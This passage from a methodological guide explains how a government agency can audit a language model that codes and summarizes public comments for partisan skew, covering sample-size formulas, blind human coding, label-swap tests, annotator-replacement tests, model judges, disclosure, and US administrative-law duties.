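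Once revisions stop helping, the agency should freeze the codebook, the prompt and the choice of model, because changing the prompt can shift totals a lot, as in Kotte's test of abortion posts. The audit then needs fresh responses, since a prompt tuned on the pilot sample will look better there than elsewhere. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of current practice, adds that trying several prompts only finds the best of an arbitrary few. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that researchers register their analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so they can't have tried it beforehand.

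### How many responses people need to code

The sample has to be large enough to reveal a difference in recall between the two sides. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the recalls, the number of responses needed from each side is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. For recalls of 0.90 and 0.85, $n$ is about 680. Recall counts only the responses to which the code truly applies, so if it applies to 30 percent of each side's responses, people have to code about 2,300 responses per side to find 680.

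| Recall on the two sides | Responses per side that hold the code | Coded per side if 30% hold it | Coded per side if 5% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 680 | 2,300 | 13,700 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 200 | 650 | 3,900 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 60 | 200 | 1,200 |

A check of 200 responses, 100 from each side, can't rule out a five-point gap in recall between the sides. The code would apply to only about 30 responses on each side, which gives the check roughly a 9 percent chance of detecting the gap. Even if the model found 27 of the 30 on both sides, its true recall could still differ by up to 15 points in either direction.

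Coding the larger sample is feasible for a major rule. DSIT reported that coding 600 responses by hand took six hours in the UK government's 2024 test of Consult. At that speed, two people would each need about 46 hours to code 4,600 comments. A collection of 1,000 comments is too small for this kind of test, but staff could read them all.

Precision takes less work, because the auditor can sample directly from the responses to which the model gave the code. About 680 of those per side would reveal a difference between 0.90 and 0.85, however rare the code is. For the recall of a rare code, the agency can add responses that a keyword search or any of several models picks out. It must record each response's chance of selection, $\pi_i$, and give it a weight of $w_i = 1/\pi_i$:

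$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, T_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i\, T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if people gave the response the code, $M_i$ is 1 if the model did, and both are otherwise 0. Unequal weights widen the margin of error, so the sizes in the table are minimums for such a sample. The same sample can also serve to correct the published percentages.

An audit that tests each of 15 codes once has a 54 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model treats both sides equally. The agency should therefore name the few codes that matter most before it starts, and treat surprising results for the others as leads to check on new responses.

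### Finding out which side a response comes from

A survey can ask for party affiliation. Whoever runs the model should match the answers to the responses only after the model has run, because a party label in the prompt can change the codes. Consultations rarely ask about party, but many have a closed question, such as "Do you agree with this proposal?", next to the text box. The answer is often more useful than party affiliation, because officials mainly need to know whether the model treats supporters and opponents of the proposal equally. The type of organization, such as a union or a trade association, is a rougher substitute that reveals little about individuals.

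If none of these is available, the people who code the sample can also record each writer's side, using "unclear" where the text doesn't show it. This takes no extra work for codes such as "support" and "oppose", because the recall for each code is already the recall for that side.

Guessing someone's party from their writing is less reliable. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), five human annotators each read 50 comments per Reddit user and judged whether the user was a Republican or a Democrat. They were right 85 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92 percent of the time. A consultation usually collects only one comment per person.

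Wrong side labels hide skew by mixing the two groups. If the sides are equally large, 85 percent of the labels are right and the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the coding errors, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to (2 × 0.85 − 1) × 5 = 3.5 points. Detecting it takes about 1,400 responses per side that contain the code, twice as many as before. The problem is worse if the same model guesses each respondent's side and codes the responses. A model that reads a sarcastic opponent as a supporter would also label the respondent a supporter, so the error would not show up in the audit.

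### Coding blind and reporting errors by side

Two people should code the sample without seeing the model's codes or each other's, and a third should settle their disagreements. The UK trials showed that people who start from a model's codes tend to agree with them more. Ideally, the two coders would have different politics.

The 2024 test of Consult had much of this structure. Two policy advisers each reviewed 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. GPT-4o matched the senior adviser's themes for 62 percent of responses, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the two advisers. The model matched the reference about 85 percent of the time on whether a response was for or against the proposal, which DSIT describes as comparable to the advisers.

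The published record doesn't report that 15 percent error separately for supporters and opponents, which is the breakdown an auditor would most want. If the errors fell mostly on opponents, the reported level of support would be too high. The errors could also affect the themes, because the version of Consult in that record sorted responses by agreement before listing themes, and would have grouped a misread opponent with supporters.

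Human codes need checking too. The advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases (2.4 percent). That rate is high enough to make a five-point gap less clear, but a simple program can catch many of these mistakes.

### Swapping party names

A swap test applies the method of the Austrian experiment to the agency's own comments, changing only the party label. It needs no human codes, because the auditor compares the model's codes for the same comment under different labels. Some codes can also change because of random variation between runs.

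*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) uses a good design for such an audit. The researchers had models, in the role of different voters, judge posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. The models judged each post four times, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. A post counts only if it has all four judgments, so every comparison is between judgments of the same text.

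Suppose the agency does this with 400 comments, opening each with "As a Democrat" in one run and "As a Republican" in the other. Switching from the Democratic to the Republican version moves 24 comments into "oppose" and 6 out of it. The net change is 18 comments, or 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Finding an effect of that size by comparing recall between the parties would take thousands of human codes.

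The agency has to test the model it plans to use, because the direction of the effect can differ between models. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how models judge the truth of politically neutral claims from a "Proud Democrat" or a "Proud Republican". Further training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B more doubtful of claims with the Republican label, relative to the Democratic one, but it had the opposite effect on OLMo 2 32B. Three model families also called claims false less often with the Democratic label than with no label. Any self-description may have had this effect, so a swap test should include a nonpolitical label such as "As a gardener".

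Politicians' names can also affect how a model codes a comment. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which covers six languages and nearly 25 million data points, reports that changing the politician named in a sentence significantly affected the sentiment codes of every model tested. An agency that finds this effect can replace names with neutral placeholders before coding, though this removes information that is sometimes needed to interpret an ambiguous comment.

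A model can pass a swap test and still have a partisan skew, because it can detect a writer's side without a label. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a single direction in one model's internal activity that separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Given a random tweet from each party, a ranking based on that direction would order the two correctly about 94 percent of the time. Ordinary commenters are probably harder to tell apart than politicians. But slang, sarcasm and legal language remain in the text after the names are removed, and only a comparison with the human-coded sample can show whether the model misreads them.

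### Comparing models, prompts and repeated runs

The agency should also code the sample with at least one other model and one reworded prompt, and run its chosen combination several times. Kotte recommends comparing two or more combinations of model and prompt before drawing conclusions about totals. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) treats this as a form of reliability between prompts. Its reworded instructions change only the phrasing, for example from "does not omit any important information" to "nothing important is missing".

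Running a model repeatedly measures only its consistency. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found the Llama models almost perfectly consistent across runs, while OpenAI's models varied more. Taking the majority code across the runs didn't bring any model closer to the human coders overall.

Agreement between different setups can also mislead. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examines TikTok comments on videos from German parties. Among the major parties, all four language model setups found the highest share of anti-immigrant comments under videos from the center-right CDU/CSU (25 to 38 percent). The share was lower for the far-right AfD (22 to 30 percent). In 5,000 comments coded by crowd workers, the share was roughly the same for every party (19 to 26 percent), and the CDU/CSU did not rank above the AfD. The crowd workers may have made mistakes too, but an auditor who compared only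 the four setups would have seen a stable ranking and had no reason to question it.

### Checking leftovers and the summary

The responses coded "none of the above" show what the codebook lacks. The agency should compare their share on each side. If it is 3 percent among supporters and 9 percent among opponents, the codebook probably covers supporters' reasons better. In the 40,000 comments, that would be 720 and 1,440 responses, few enough for staff to read. Staff should also read a sample of the responses coded "no reason given", because Scotland's reviewers found many of their missing views there. If several people make the same new point, the agency should add a code for it and run the coding again on the whole collection. Staff need to do this even if officials checked the list of themes earlier, because that check can easily miss rare views.

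To make the summary checkable, each comment needs an identifying number, and each sentence in the summary should list the comments it is based on. A person then reads those comments, or a random sample if there are hundreds, and checks that the sentence has the position, the reason, the speaker and any count right. A model can cite comments that fit its sentence and leave out others that contradict it, so the checker should also read a few random comments with the same code. Tracing sentences back to comments can't reveal a position the summary omits, so the checker also has to go through the table of counts and look for each position in the summary.

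Finally, people from each side should rate how well the summary captures their own opinion. Each should write that opinion down first, as in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, to have something definite to compare the summary with. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, about 63 people per side are enough to detect a half-point gap between the sides. The agency can invite commenters to do the rating. It should choose them at random within each side and recruit people with minority positions separately. It can also use the test for justified representation by De and colleagues to look for a large group that the summary missed.

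### When a model can replace a human coder

The steps so far measure errors but don't set a limit on how many are acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no rule, which requires at least three people to code the same 50 to 100 responses.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each response, it counts how many of the remaining coders the model matches, and how many the left-out person matches. Let $\rho^{\text{model}}$ be the share of responses on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^{\text{human}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data show, at the chosen level of significance, that

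$$\rho^{\text{model}} > \rho^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model may replace human coders if it beats at least half of them after a correction for running several tests.

"Beats" overstates the result, because a model can do slightly worse than a coder and still count as beating them. Suppose three skilled coders each do better than the model on 15 of 100 comments and worse on 10, with ties on the rest. Then $\rho^{\text{model}}$ is 0.85 and $\rho^{\text{human}}$ is 0.90 for each coder. The model is behind by 0.05, which is significantly less than the allowance of 0.15, so it counts as beating all three.

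Calderon and colleagues tried the rule on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, given the right prompting. On a task about how climate articles frame their subject, GPT-4o beat all four human coders, while Mistral 7B beat only one.

The original test requires the same people to code every response, or at least large shared sets of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human codes per response, replaces one with the model's code, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the disagreement, 1 − alpha, rises by no more than 10 percent. If the human alpha is 0.60, alpha in the mixed group must be significantly above 0.56. About 100 responses were often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and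 video, models passed in 47 percent of the model-dataset combinations, even with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets.

Neither test is designed to find partisan skew. The model in the invented example missed 30 of the 50 local-control comments, yet it would get only about 3 of 100 random comments wrong. It would still pass the 2025 test with the strictest allowance if it were compared with three coders who made no mistakes.

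Omar and colleagues show that pooling human coders can hide a model's failure with particular groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test pooled all the coders. When the researchers ran it separately for 13 demographic groups of coders, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latino coders. An agency could likewise run the test separately with Democratic and Republican coders, using at least three from each party. This would show whether the model codes comments the way each party's coders do. The agency would still need error rates for each side's comments to learn whether the model codes them equally well.

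Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when the human coders' alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass if the coders barely agree. This minimum for running the test is far below the alpha Krippendorff requires for data that people will rely on.

### Using a model as the auditor

A second model can check thousands of codes for a few dollars, but it may share the first one's mistakes, such as taking sarcasm literally.

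The evidence on using models to judge summaries is discouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested general-purpose models as judges, giving them the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the human raters. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any measure. It was about 0.30 to 0.35 for how well a summary represented the person's opinion, and close to zero for the smallest models on some measures.

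Part of the gap may come from differences among the human raters. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so nobody knows how closely a second person with the same opinion would have agreed. The small judge that the researchers trained on human ratings did better than the general models. It took 0.03 seconds per rating, while most general models took more than eight seconds. It also ranked five summarizing models for neutrality in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For representativeness, the correlation was 0.60, which could easily arise by chance with only five models.

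Model judges are more useful for choosing what people should read. A judge can search 40,000 comments for possible examples of a rare position, or flag sentences in a summary that the cited comments don't seem to support. A person then reads them and decides. If an agency relies on a model's verdicts, it should test the judge on the blind-coded sample as it tests the coder, with separate results for each side.

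### What to publish

An outsider can assess the work only if the agency publishes the codebook, the full prompt, the exact model version and the dates on which it ran. The audit results should include the sampling plan, the agreement between the human coders, and recall and precision for each code and side, with margins of error. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also ask researchers to report how they arrived at the final prompt, including what they changed and how that affected the output, but acknowledge that this doesn't stop anyone from searching for a prompt that gives the results they want. Vallejo Vera and Driggers advise publishing the output of every run and the rule for settling differences between runs. Companies retire old models, so the stored output may be all that anyone can check later.

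Survey researchers can follow GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 checklist for behavioral and social science by Feuerriegel and colleagues. As reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the checklist covers models that label or summarize data and calls for separate entries if a study uses several models for different purposes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) goes through its 14 core items, which include the model's identity, the prompt text, validation and the availability of code. The checklist standardizes reporting but doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a study that completes it can still have high error rates.

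The UK government publishes transparency records for its algorithmic tools. DSIT's May 2025 record for Consult is more informative than most descriptions of such tools because it names GPT-4o, explains each processing step and includes the test results. DSIT also notes unresolved legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. But under "model version" the record lists only "2024-02-01", which is the version of the programming interface. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024, so the date can't identify which release of the model did the coding.

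### Legal duties in the United States

US agencies have to answer significant comments, so recall matters more than precision when a model looks for them. Suppose 300 of the 40,000 comments raise a point that the agency must answer. A model with 95 percent recall would find 285 and miss 15, any of which could become the basis of a lawsuit. The agency can accept many false alarms to miss fewer comments, since even at 30 percent precision, staff would have only 950 flagged comments to read.

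Agencies already often hire contractors to read and summarize comments, and AI mainly changes the speed and scale, according to a post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Using AI instead matters in court if nobody can explain the result. Lee reported in August 2026 that former federal officials see a risk that courts will overturn rules made with AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said it is generally impossible to understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. An audit can't explain that either, but it can give a court a record of how often the model was wrong and what staff did about it.

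According to another post on Notice & Comment, the spirit of the Act requires more, including at least information on how the model was trained, so that courts can judge whether improper factors influenced it. The post describes federal procurement rules as a major obstacle because those covering most AI purchases are poorly suited to obtaining this information. An agency can get error rates for each side more easily, since it can measure them without the developer's help.

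The law is unsettled on whether agencies must disclose their use of AI. In a recommendation quoted by Public Citizen, the Administrative Conference of the United States suggests that agencies "might prioritize transparency", but that wording creates no obligation. Ascher doubts that the Act's disclosure requirements, as courts now interpret them, cover every use of AI in rulemaking. He proposes that commenters request disclosure in their comments and give legal and policy reasons, because the agency would then probably owe them a reasoned response. Commenters could request the model's error rates on each side in the same way.
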